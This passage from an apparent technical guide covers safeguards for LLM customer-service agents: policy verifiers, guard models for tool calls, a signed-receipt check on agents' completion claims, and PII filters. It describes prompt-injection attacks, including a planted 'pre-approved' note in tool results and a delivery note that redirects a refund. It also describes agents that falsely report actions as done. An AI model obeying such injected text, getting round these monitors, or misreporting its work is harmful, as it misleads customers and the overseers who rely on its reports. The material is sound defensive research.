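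Kang and colleagues also tested the verifier without the dialogue. It received the policy and the record of tool calls and results, but none of the messages between customer and agent. The agent succeeded in none of 104 attempts at tasks that called for a legitimate change, compared with 27 when the verifier also received the dialogue.

The zero is unsurprising, because the airline requires an explicit yes before any change and the verifier's input no longer included one. The agent did slightly better on the refusal tasks when the verifier lacked the dialogue, since a check that blocks almost everything rarely allows a forbidden change. This version of the verifier had no checklist, and it performed poorly even with the dialogue restored. GPT 5.4 then solved only 2 of the 26 legitimate tasks in all four attempts, compared with 5 when there was no guard.

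### When no call triggers the check

PolicyGuard helped much less in τ²-bench's other two customer-service domains. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the number of tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 68 to 69 in retail and from 22 to 23 in telecom, out of 114 in each.

*PolicyGuide*, a follow-up paper by Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), explains the telecom result. A telecom agent often guides customers through repairs on their own phones. It has to diagnose the problem, give an instruction and confirm that it worked, in that order. The agent can skip a step without making a mutating call, so the verifier never runs. About 54% of the telecom policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in airline and retail.

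PolicyGuide compiles the policy into a flow chart and runs the verifier before the agent answers each customer message. The verifier determines how far the conversation has progressed and gives the agent the next step. The share of telecom tasks solved every time rose from 19% to 61%. The gains over PolicyGuard were small in airline tasks (4 points) and retail tasks (about 1 point).

The agent needed the verifier as well as the chart. On 40 telecom tasks, GPT 5.4 solved 25% of the tasks every time on its own, 33% with the chart in its prompt, and 68% with the verifier following the chart. On 40 retail tasks, adding the chart to its prompt reduced its score from 58% to 35%.

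PolicyGuide's enforcement is less strict than PolicyGuard's. It stops the first unauthorized mutating call after a customer message but lets later ones through until the customer writes again. If an agent ignored the advice and immediately repeated the refund call, the call would go through. The shop could use this kind of guidance for long procedures and still keep a strict check on `issue_refund`.

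JevAct also produced large gains on telecom tasks. It checks whether the agent is giving up before trying the required repairs, and it raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs from 40% to 81%. The gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. The other τ²-bench results also rely on simulated customers, and real customers may behave differently.

### Guarantees and lost meaning

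The main objection to an LLM verifier is that its judgment isn't guaranteed to be right. It can misread the policy, a customer may persuade it to change its verdict, and its verdicts may change when the developer switches models. Compiled rules always give the same verdict on the same facts. When *LEANGUARD* rejects a call, it can also search for a similar call that keeps the customer's intent and prove that the policy allows that call. Such certainty is valuable for refunds.

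Kang and colleagues reply that the certainty begins only after a person or model has translated the policy into code, and the translation can lose or change part of the policy.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often a language model makes errors when it translates policies into rules. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline policy and 13% of those for the retail policy. One retail rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have got past it. When the researchers switched off all the checks, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules could not work.

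Other mistranslated rules run without errors. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The researchers found the mistake by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

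The finished airline rules contained a subtler error. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a block on a tool that also handles cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. The researchers' hand-written comparison rules had the same error, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

Translating a policy into rules can also work well. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model compiled the airline policy into 16 rules in a single call, and the rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. However, the tests cover only the cases their writers thought of.

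Yu and colleagues also rebuilt a verifier in the style of PolicyGuard and tested it against their compiled rules on the airline tasks. In a single attempt, the agent succeeded 47.2% of the time with the verifier and 47.6% with the rules. It solved 38% of the tasks in all five attempts with the verifier and 32% with the rules, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a local model as the verifier, the five-attempt share fell to 16%. A company that can't send its customers' conversations to an outside model provider therefore has a stronger reason to use compiled rules.

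The program for these compiled rules records facts from tool results and the customer's messages, but never from the agent's claims. It also requires a new confirmation for each change, so a customer's yes to one refund doesn't authorize a second. Code has difficulty recognizing consent in all the ways a customer might phrase it. Kang and colleagues point out that PCAS, an earlier rule-based system, searches for keywords and can miss a paraphrase.

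Splitting the checks between code and a judge model, as JevAct does, may be the best approach. Code checks dates, amounts and other facts in the tool records, and the judge answers questions about what the customer requested or confirmed. JevAct counts the judge's answer as a no only if the judge gives yes a probability of 5% or less. In a single run of 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 50% with no checks, 57% with the judge alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Most of the gain came from the code, but one run is too little data to determine the exact proportions.

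A translated policy also misses errors that the policy doesn't mention. Of 260 labeled calls from JevAct's development, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those violated none of the compiled questions. The questions covered the airline's rules more fully than the customer's request. In the shop, a refund could meet every condition in the policy and still be for the wrong pair of boots. A verifier that reads the conversation might catch this if it is prompted to check whether the call matches the request. For large refunds, the shop could also have a person approve the call.

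### The verifier's own mistakes

Kang and colleagues examined individual verdicts and found that verifiers passed some bad calls and blocked some good ones. In one airline conversation, the agent claimed that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. The Sonnet verifier accepted this claim without support from a tool result and passed the call, which the airline's system then rejected because the balance was too low. The Gemini verifier also relied on the agent's claim when it passed a call involving a flight that did not exist on the requested date.

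The tools' own checks kept both calls from changing anything, and the benchmark scored both tasks as successes. Tools without those checks would have carried out the calls that the verifier wrongly approved. The prompt already included the instruction to trust only tool results, so including it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Kang and colleagues suggest letting the verifier make its own read-only lookups or requiring it to cite the tool result behind each mark.

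The Gemini verifier also sometimes applied rules far too literally. One customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier blocked the call because the answer was not simply the word "yes". The agent solved that task in all four attempts without a guard, but only once with PolicyGuard. In another conversation, the verifier required a formal offer of insurance with its price and benefits, although the customer had already declined insurance. The number of successful attempts at that task fell from four to two.

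Attacks had a modest effect. Kang and colleagues tested three on the 24 refusal tasks: customers claimed a supervisor's approval, customers claimed to have completed earlier steps, or tool results contained a planted note reading "pre-approved". With PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4 solved 21 to 23 tasks in all four attempts, depending on the attack, compared with 16 to 18 without it.

The planted note is the most worrying attack because the verifier has instructions to trust tool results, and the note sits inside one. Text that a stranger wrote in the shop's delivery notes would reach the verifier the same way. In the test, a mutating call got through in 2 of 96 attempts with PolicyGuard and 11 of 96 without it, and the researchers found that the note caused neither of those 2. But they tried only one wording, so a more persuasive note might work better.

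The published counts of correct and incorrect verdicts need careful interpretation, because no person labeled each call. Each call takes its label from its task, so a block counts as a catch if the task requires a refusal and as a false alarm if the task requires a change. Under this labeling, PolicyGuard with GPT 5.4 caught all 14 calls in the refusal tasks but raised false alarms on 95 of the 233 calls in tasks that required a change.

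That would be a false-positive rate of 41%, but many of the 95 blocks may have been right. If a customer is entitled to a booking and the agent tries to make it before asking for consent, the verifier should block the call. Under the inherited label, this block still counts as a false alarm. Recall is also uncertain, because there were only four calls to catch. The Sonnet verifier caught three, which is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 30% to 95%.

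### Checking the reply against the record

PolicyGuard checks only mutating calls, so it would not stop the shop's agent from telling a customer that a refund had gone through when it had not. A verifier can also compare the final reply with what the tools returned. Maxwell (2026) built a version of this check, *Epistemic Guard*, that uses an 83-megabyte language classifier instead of a large language model and runs without a graphics processor.

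A proxy between the agent and its tool servers writes a signed receipt for each call. The receipt records the tool, its arguments, a digital fingerprint of the output, whether the tool ran, and whether it succeeded. The signing key stays outside the agent's process, so the agent can't forge a receipt. When the agent has written its reply, the check has two stages:

1. The classifier looks for statements that an action has been completed, such as "I've refunded your order". Code first sets aside negations, conditionals and quotations. If no such statement remains, the reply passes.
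2. Code compares each statement with the receipts for successful calls. It matches the type of action, the number of actions, and any named file, web address, email address or identifier. If nothing matches, the check returns the unsupported words and a message asking the agent to try again.

If `issue_refund` failed, its receipt would record the failure and could not support a claim that the refund went through. But Maxwell does not list amounts of money among the details to match, so a reply that reported an $80 refund as $90 might pass.

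The check was right on 93.2% of 250 prepared examples. It caught 96.7% of the replies that made unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10.2% of the others. Two general language models with 12 and 14 billion parameters were right about 87% and 86% of the time when given the same information. The examples were a fairly easy test of the receipts, because 100 of the 250 came from chats in which the model had no tools.

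A second test used 60 replies from agents whose tool calls had gone through the proxy, some of them with deliberate faults. The check caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but flagged 13 of 34 acceptable replies (38%). The classifier alone flagged 71% of them, so the receipts helped. The 12-billion-parameter model did about as well overall as the full check.

Seven of the 13 false alarms came from sentences in which the agent truthfully said it had tried something but failed. The check had split them at the comma and treated the first half as a claim of success. The other six involved tool names, such as `execute_sql`, that the code could not match to an action. Maxwell chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer false claims, because a false alarm only leads to another attempt at the reply. The receipts also depend on the tools reporting accurately. If a payment server reports success without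 paying, the proxy signs a valid receipt for a refund that never happened.

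## How does a guard model reach its verdict, and can it judge actions?

Developers make a guard model by fine-tuning a language model on thousands of labeled conversations until it outputs a short verdict instead of a reply.

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023. As Inan, Upasani and colleagues explain in *Llama Guard* (2023), the model's prompt has four parts:

1. a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what each one forbids and allows
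2. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the agent's
3. the conversation
4. the required format of the answer

The first line of the guard model's answer must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the numbers of the violated categories. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe under the category for criminal planning.

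To make the training data, the researchers took opening messages from a public dataset and had a Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, whose job is to provoke harmful behavior from models, then labeled 13,997 pairs of messages and replies. Coverage was uneven, with 4,292 replies under criminal planning but only 96 under suicide and self-harm.

In some training examples, the list of categories in the prompt left out the one that the conversation violated, and the label was changed to "safe". This taught the model to apply the categories listed in its prompt, so a developer can remove one that doesn't suit an application or describe a new one, though the model wasn't trained on the new category.

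### From a probability to a decision

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as a score:

s = Pr(first token is "unsafe" | categories, conversation).

The application flags the text if s is at or above a threshold t. If the application reads only the printed verdict, the effective threshold is about 0.5.

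Suppose a guard scores ten replies from the shop's agent. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens a customer over a bad review | Yes | 0.97 |
| Insults a customer's nationality | Yes | 0.88 |
| Explains how to cut off a jammed boot with a knife | No | 0.71 |
| Coaches a customer in faking damage to get a refund | Yes | 0.62 |
| Repeats a delivery driver's insult in order to apologize for it | No | 0.44 |
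| Recommends cleaning boots with a mixture that gives off toxic gas | Yes | 0.35 |
| Four routine replies | No | 0.20 or less |

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful replies but also flags more acceptable ones:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
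| 0.3 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The harmless advice about the knife scores higher than two of the four harmful replies, so any threshold that catches all four also flags the advice. Catching all four without that false alarm would require a better model.

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let m be the cost of missing a harmful reply and a the cost of a false alarm. If the score is a true probability of harm, flagging is worthwhile when s·m > (1 − s)·a, which gives a threshold of

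t = a / (a + m).

If a guard's score is a true probability and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the shop should flag anything that scores 0.1 or more. Because the score may not be a true probability, it is safer for staff to label a few hundred of the shop's own replies and choose the threshold that works best on them.

### A middle label

Qwen3Guard, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others would not. In strict mode the application treats controversial content as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe.

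According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the training data contains 1.19 million prompts and replies. It includes pairs of similar sentences, such as requests for instructions on making a bomb and on making a cake, so that the model does not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Larger Qwen models supplied most of the labels by voting.

Few examples had the middle label, "controversial", at first, so the developers relabeled some of the others. They split the data in half and trained two models on one half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. Both models labeled the other half, and the developers gave an example the middle label wherever the models' labels differed. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The middle label therefore marks cases near the models' borderline between safe and unsafe, which may not be the ones a shop's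 managers would argue about.

Switching modes has much the same effect as moving a threshold. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a rival guard from the software company ServiceNow, tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on about 44,700 ordinary prompts and conversations. Strict mode caught 94% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 18% of the safe ones. Loose mode caught 87% and wrongly flagged 9%.

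Whether strict or loose mode scores better depends on how the test defines harm. In Qwen's own tests of user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 69 in strict mode and 81 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation dataset. On NVIDIA's Aegis dataset, it scored 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode. Qwen's headline average of 90 uses the better mode for each dataset, but a shop would need its own labeled data to make that choice.

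### A policy supplied at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy written by the developer together with the content to be judged, reasons in text that the developer can read, and then gives its verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two versions, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Developers can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (OpenAI, 2025).

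A developer can change gpt-oss-safeguard's policy by editing the prompt, whereas changing a conventional classifier's policy means collecting new examples and retraining it. OpenAI suggests that a review site could write a policy for spotting fake reviews. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) includes a set of ready-made policies for protecting teenagers.

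This flexibility does not guarantee accuracy. One of OpenAI's tests gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right under all of them. The larger model got 46.3% right and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning takes time and computing power.

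### Does a bigger guard do better?

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how well guards label harmful replies. It uses a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores from several benchmarks and gives more weight to those with more examples.

| Guard | Parameters | Weighted F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 64.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 0.6 billion | 79.2 |
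| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 4 billion | 81.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 8 billion | 81.3 |

Llama Guard 4 dates from April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025), and the website Tech Jack Solutions still described it as the current release in mid-2026. The smallest Qwen3Guard model has a twentieth as many parameters as Llama Guard 4 but scores 15 points higher. A Qwen3Guard model 13 times as large as the smallest scores only 2 points higher still. For labeling replies, the training data and the definition of harm seem to matter far more than size, so a team could reasonably start with the smallest model.

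Part of the gap between the two families comes from how readily each flags content. In *AprielGuard*'s tests on ordinary content, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6% of safe items and caught 67% of unsafe ones. Qwen3Guard in loose mode wrongly flagged 9% of safe items but caught 20 percentage points more of the unsafe ones, so a difference in caution probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### A call with no harmful words

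The refund to the new card matches no category in Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard, but some other harmful actions might match one. Qwen3Guard's categories for replies include violence, sexual content, self-harm, copyright and the unauthorized disclosure of personal data. The last of these might catch an email containing another customer's address. Llama Guard 4 has a category for abuse of code interpreters, which could apply to a malicious script.

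Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, tested whether guards can judge tool calls that serve a malicious purpose. Their benchmark, TS-Bench, gives a guard the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, the tool descriptions and one pending call. The calls come from three existing collections of agent tests:

- *AgentHarm* (731 calls) includes malicious requests from users, such as making a fake video of two politicians and posting it as real. In these runs, calls to plainly harmful tools count as unsafe and all other calls as controversial.
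- *ASB* (5,237 calls) has an attacker's instruction in the user's message or in a tool result. The instruction directs the agent to an attack tool, and about half of these tools have names or descriptions that reveal their purpose.
- *AgentDojo* (1,220 calls) has instructions hidden in what the agent reads, which try to make it misuse an ordinary tool such as `send_email`.

The researchers compared content guards with GPT-4o and with TS-Guard, their own model trained on tool calls. The table gives the strict results, in which controversial calls count as unsafe. Accuracy is the share of all calls the guard labeled correctly. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and number of calls.

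| Test set | Guard | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Llama Guard 3 8B | 82% | 81% | 18% | 86 |
| | Qwen3Guard 8B | 81% | 85% | 31% | 86 |
| | GPT-4o | 75% | 96% | 78% | 85 |
| | TS-Guard | 85% | 97% | 46% | 90 |
| ASB | Llama Guard 3 8B | 55% | 15% | 8% | 25 |
| | Qwen3Guard 8B | 54% | 8% | 3% | 14 |
| | GPT-4o | 66% | 60% | 29% | 63 |
| | TS-Guard | 95% | 94% | 4% | 95 |
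| AgentDojo | Llama Guard 3 8B | 75% | 22% | 4% | 33 |
| | Qwen3Guard 8B | 71% | 2% | 1% | 3 |
| | GPT-4o | 56% | 100% | 62% | 57 |
| | TS-Guard | 92% | 89% | 7% | 86 |

The content guards do well on AgentHarm because the user's words reveal the harm. In strict mode, every call in a malicious run counts as unsafe, so a guard can score well by judging the request alone. Qwen3Guard catches 2% of the unsafe calls in AgentDojo, where the user's request is innocent and the harm lies in what the agent does. Its 71% accuracy there is no better than that of a guard that never flags anything.

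GPT-4o, by contrast, caught every unsafe call in AgentDojo but wrongly flagged 62% of the acceptable ones. Mou and colleagues attribute such results to guards that treat any injected text in the history as a reason to block, even if the agent ignored it. If a shop used such a guard, one suspicious delivery note could block every later step in the conversation.

### Training a guard on tool calls

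TS-Guard began as a general model with 7 billion parameters. It writes a short analysis and then answers three questions: whether the user's request is malicious, whether an attack has influenced the pending call, and how harmful the call is (0, 0.5 or 1). Mou and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,193 labeled calls. The model generates several responses to each example, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a response starts at 1 and falls by a third for each question answered wrongly.

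TS-Guard's results depend heavily on how an application treats its middle rating, 0.5. Loose mode lets calls with this rating through, and TS-Guard gave it to many unsafe calls in AgentDojo. Its recall on that test set falls from 89% to 53% in loose mode, even though the set has no controversial labels. In this mode, GPT-4o has a higher F1 than TS-Guard on both AgentHarm and AgentDojo. A shop using TS-Guard would therefore need to stop calls rated 0.5 as well as those rated 1.

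Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, addressed another weakness in the training data. If a payment tool appears mostly in attacks, a guard may learn to distrust the tool itself. Their data generator, StepGen, uses a language model to write four versions of each scenario. For the shop, they might look like this:

1. *Unsafe.* The agent looks up an order, reads a delivery note telling it to refund a stranger's card, and does so.
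2. *Refuse.* The agent reads the same note and declines to make the refund.
3. *Aware.* The agent reads the same note, points out the problem, and refunds the original card instead.
4. *Benign.* In a separate conversation with no malicious note, the agent uses the same tools to make a proper refund.

The first three versions are identical up to the risky step, so the guard has to learn from the action that follows. Adding the benign versions raised F1 on the AgentHarm calls from 69 to 75.

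StepGuard has 4 billion parameters. It was trained first on 3,000 of these examples and then with reinforcement learning on another 4,000. After the first stage, it classified 91% of unsafe cases correctly but flagged too many safe ones, getting only 69% of those right. The second stage therefore measures accuracy on safe and unsafe cases separately and gives more weight to whichever is lower. Recall on unsafe cases fell to 86%, and the false-positive rate fell from 31% to 22%. Raising the threshold for flagging a case would make a similar trade, but here overall accuracy also rose, from 79.7% to 82.2%.

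On the AgentDojo calls from TS-Bench, StepGuard was right 95.7% of the time, compared with 93.9% for GPT-5.4 and 91.7% for TS-Guard. But on 416 AgentHarm calls it got only 73.8% right, less than Llama Guard 3 (82.2%) or Qwen3Guard (80.0%). The gap seems to come from StepGuard's training data, most of which concerns injected instructions. With 1,000 examples of openly harmful requests added to that data, its accuracy on the AgentHarm calls rose by 8.3 points, to about the level of Llama Guard 3, while its F1 on AgentDojo barely changed.

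### What happens to the agent's work?

Zheng, Li and colleagues also placed guards around a working agent, where a false alarm can stop a legitimate task. They tested the guards on AgentDojo, AgentHarm and AgentDyn, a newer test of defenses against injected instructions. In the table, "attacks" is the share of injected attacks that succeeded, "harm" is a score for how far the agent carried out malicious requests, and "tasks" is the share of legitimate tasks it completed. Qwen3-4B is a general-purpose model of the same family and size as StepGuard.

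| Guard | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn tasks | AgentHarm harm | AgentHarm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.3% | 93.0% | 15.7% | 70.0% | 14.0 | 67.3% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% | 5.4 | 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% | 3.4 | 52.8% |

On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped nearly all attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks, but it added about 0.6 seconds per call. Qwen3-4B halved the number of successful attacks without any special training, so the training accounts for only part of the benefit. StepGuard did worse on AgentDyn, where almost one attack in ten still succeeded.

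The drop in legitimate tasks completed was largest on AgentHarm, where StepGuard cut the harm score by 85% but the agent's completion rate fell from 71% to 53%. For a shop whose customers are nearly all honest, losing that many tasks would probably outweigh the harm prevented.

### Judging a whole run

AprielGuard, ServiceNow's 8-billion-parameter guard, judges records of an agent's work, which can include plans, tool calls, memory and messages between agents. ServiceNow's researchers built a test of 4,326 such records and compared results on it with results on ordinary content. The table shows the share of unsafe items that each guard caught.

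| Guard | Ordinary content | Agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (loose) | 87% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 94% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 86% | 46% |
| AprielGuard 8B | 89% | 77% |

Every guard did worse on agent records, but AprielGuard's performance dropped the least, and its training data had included such records. It wrongly flagged only 2% of safe records. Its recall fell to 67% when it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict.

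Among the guards made for content, gpt-oss-safeguard did best on agent records, and its false-positive rate was also 2%. It has no built-in list of harms, so the researchers gave it AprielGuard's list as its policy. This may have given it an advantage over guards that used their own categories.

High recall could also be misleading in this test. One version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 86% of unsafe records but also flagged 83% of safe ones, so it was almost useless for separating the two. *AprielGuard* reports a false-positive rate of 32% for Llama Guard 4, but this is inconsistent with the 79% precision reported beside it.

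### Have the guards just learned their benchmarks?

A guard trained on tool calls may recognize attacks written by one research team but fail on those written by others. The teams that built TS-Guard and AprielGuard also built the tests on which these guards excel. *AprielGuard* reports agent results only on ServiceNow's in-house test, so its 77% is weak evidence of how the guard would perform elsewhere.

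TS-Guard had its best result on ASB, which also supplied most of its training examples. The ASB training calls came from three fields, such as autonomous driving, and the test calls from seven others, such as finance and medicine. Mou and colleagues found almost no close textual matches between training and test requests, so TS-Guard is unlikely to have simply memorized the answers, but the attacks in all ten fields follow the same design. TS-Guard's 92% accuracy on AgentDojo is better evidence of transfer, because it had no training examples from that benchmark.

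A harder test used 100 records from an NVIDIA dataset that neither TS-Guard nor StepGuard was trained on. Zheng, Li and colleagues labeled each record by hand according to what the agent actually did. Half were unsafe, and half of the safe ones contained a failed attack. TS-Guard's accuracy was 56%, barely better than guessing. Its published scores imply that it flagged 17 of the 50 unsafe records and 11 of the 50 safe ones. StepGuard flagged 44 unsafe records and 12 safe ones, for an accuracy of 82%.

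The comparison is somewhat unfair to TS-Guard, which was trained to judge single calls but was tested here on complete records. StepGuard was trained to judge both. The test used only 100 records, so StepGuard's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 73% to 88%.

Two further experiments suggest that StepGuard learned more than a list of known attacks. In the first, the researchers trained a version on only two sources of risk, malicious users and injected instructions, and tested it on six others from the ATBench test. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the same model without guard training and 77% for a version trained on all eight sources. But StepGuard's training data and ATBench use the same classification of risks, so the six sources were not entirely new to it.

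In the second experiment, the researchers removed every training example with a tool closely resembling one in the benchmarks. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 79.2% to 80.9%, so the guard was probably not relying on familiar tools. Neither experiment included attackers who study the guard and adjust their attacks to get past it.

### A wrong refund without an attacker

Every unsafe call in TS-Bench results from a malicious user or an injected instruction. The refund to the new card involves neither, and a guard that compares the action with the request would find no mismatch.

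StepGuard's training data is a little closer to the shop's problem. About 8% of the generated examples involve an unconfirmed action or one that exceeds the agent's authority, and another 8% involve incorrect tool parameters. The guard might therefore detect that the customer never confirmed the $80.

The shop could get a guard to apply its ban on refunds to new cards by writing the rule into the description of `issue_refund`, which both TS-Guard and StepGuard take as input. It could also give gpt-oss-safeguard the refund policy, the conversation and the pending call. The model would then act as a verifier, but OpenAI tested it on classifying text, so its scores don't indicate how often it would judge a refund correctly.

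## How does a PII filter find personal data, and how much does it find?

Before a PII filter can mask or block personal data, it has to find where each item starts and ends. Suppose the shop's agent writes this reply after the refund:

> Hi Dana, card 4012 8888 8888 1881 is closed, so I've sent the $80 to your gift card. Our courier will collect the boots from Rose Palmer at 18 Mill Lane. The receipt is on its way to dana.holt@example.com. Good luck with your knee operation!

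Besides Dana's details, the reply contains a neighbor's name and address and a piece of health information. A filter could look for these with patterns, a name recognizer, a model that labels every token, or a language model that lists what it finds.

### Patterns and checksums

A pattern, or regular expression, describes the shape of an item. An email address, for example, is a run of characters, an @ sign and a domain. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding personal data, looks for card numbers of 12 to 19 digits, according to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*. Parcel and order numbers can be just as long, so Presidio also checks the checksum, a calculation that rules out most numbers that aren't real cards.

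The standard checksum for cards is the Luhn test. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. This is the calculation for the card in the reply:

| Card digits | 4 0 1 2 | 8 8 8 8 | 8 8 8 8 | 1 8 8 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling | 8 0 2 2 | 7 8 7 8 | 7 8 7 8 | 2 8 7 1 |
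| Sum | 12 | 30 | 30 | 18 |

The total is 90, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 91 and the number would fail. The test catches any single wrong digit, but about one random number in ten passes it, so a parcel number will sometimes look like a card number.

The card detector in Purview, Microsoft's data-protection product, also uses the Luhn test but ignores numbers banks reserve for testing, according to Microsoft's *Credit card number*. The number in the reply is a well-known test number, so a developer who tried it on such a detector might wrongly conclude that the detector was broken.

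Patterns can find the card number and the email address in the reply. They can also find "18 Mill Lane" by matching a house number, capitalized words and a word such as "Lane". The name "Rose Palmer" has no such distinctive format.

### Recognizing names

A named-entity recognizer is a model trained on text in which annotators have marked the names of people, places and organizations. It learns from context as well as spelling. For example, the words "collect the boots from" in the reply suggest that a person or place comes next.

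Presidio combines a recognizer of this kind, usually from the language library spaCy, with patterns. Microsoft calls each detector a recognizer, whether it uses rules, machine learning or both. Each detection has a confidence score, and related words nearby can raise it. The application can discard detections that score below a threshold. The default threshold is zero, so developers who want fewer false alarms have to raise it.

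GLiNER, a family of small models, takes the names of the data types to find as part of its input. A developer can enter "person name" or "medical condition", and the model looks for matching text, so it could search for the knee operation without retraining. A recent version by Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) has 0.3 billion parameters and covers 42 types of personal data.

### A label for every token

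OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a token classifier, a model that labels every token in a text. OpenAI started with a language model that writes one token at a time and replaced the part that chooses the next token with one that chooses a label. OpenAI also let the model use the text on both sides of each token (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). It can then label the whole text in one pass.

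Privacy Filter has eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, three for the first, middle and last tokens of a longer item and one for an item that is a single token. One more label marks text that isn't personal, for a total of 33 (8 × 4 + 1).

If each word were one token, part of the reply would look like this:

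| from | Rose | Palmer | at | 18 | Mill | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | person, begin | person, end | none | address, begin | address, inside | address, end |

Choosing the likeliest label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose the model gives these invented probabilities:

| Label | Rose | Palmer |
|---|---|---|
| Person, begin | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Person, end | 0.00 | 0.60 |
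| Person, single | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The most likely labels are "single" for Rose and "end" for Palmer, but this sequence is invalid because an "end" label must complete a name that has already begun. Privacy Filter therefore uses a constrained Viterbi search, which finds the best complete sequence that follows the rules. "Begin, end" scores 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27, while two single names score 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, so the search marks "Rose Palmer" as one name. The real search also has weights for starting, continuing and ending an item, which a developer can adjust to catch more data, but with more false alarms.

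The knee operation fits none of the eight categories. A developer can't add a category in a prompt and would have to train the model further.

Privacy Filter also depends on clues in the text. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on 3,560 invented English examples. It found 86% of the personal data when a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" came before the data, 71% when the phrase came after, and 58% with no such phrase. For phone numbers, it found 92% with the clue first and 32% with no clue. A field name such as "phone" in a tool result might also help, but the filter can easily miss a bare number in a reply.

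### A language model's list

A developer can also ask a general language model to list the personal data in a text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, asked GPT-4o for a list of exact strings and used code to find each string in the original. The code can't find a string if the model has changed it. For example, if the model shortened an address to "18 Mill Ln", the full address would stay in the reply.

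In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) instead train language models to rewrite the whole text, replacing personal data with placeholders such as "[NAME]". This avoids a separate search for personal data, but the model could alter other words.

A language model can look for anything the prompt describes, including health information. But if the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the unfiltered data. Presidio can use a language model as one of its recognizers, and Microsoft suggests a local model for text that must stay on the premises.

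### One hundred resumes

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, compared four filters on 100 synthetic resumes for warehouse jobs. Each resume contained nine personal items to remove and six business terms to keep, such as skills and employers. The filters were:

- patterns alone
- Presidio with extra patterns for addresses, ZIP codes and dates of birth
- Presidio for names and patterns for everything else
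- spaCy's name recognizer without Presidio, plus patterns

All four also searched for the name of the resume's owner, which the system already had. The shop could likewise search for Dana's name, because it appears in the order record.

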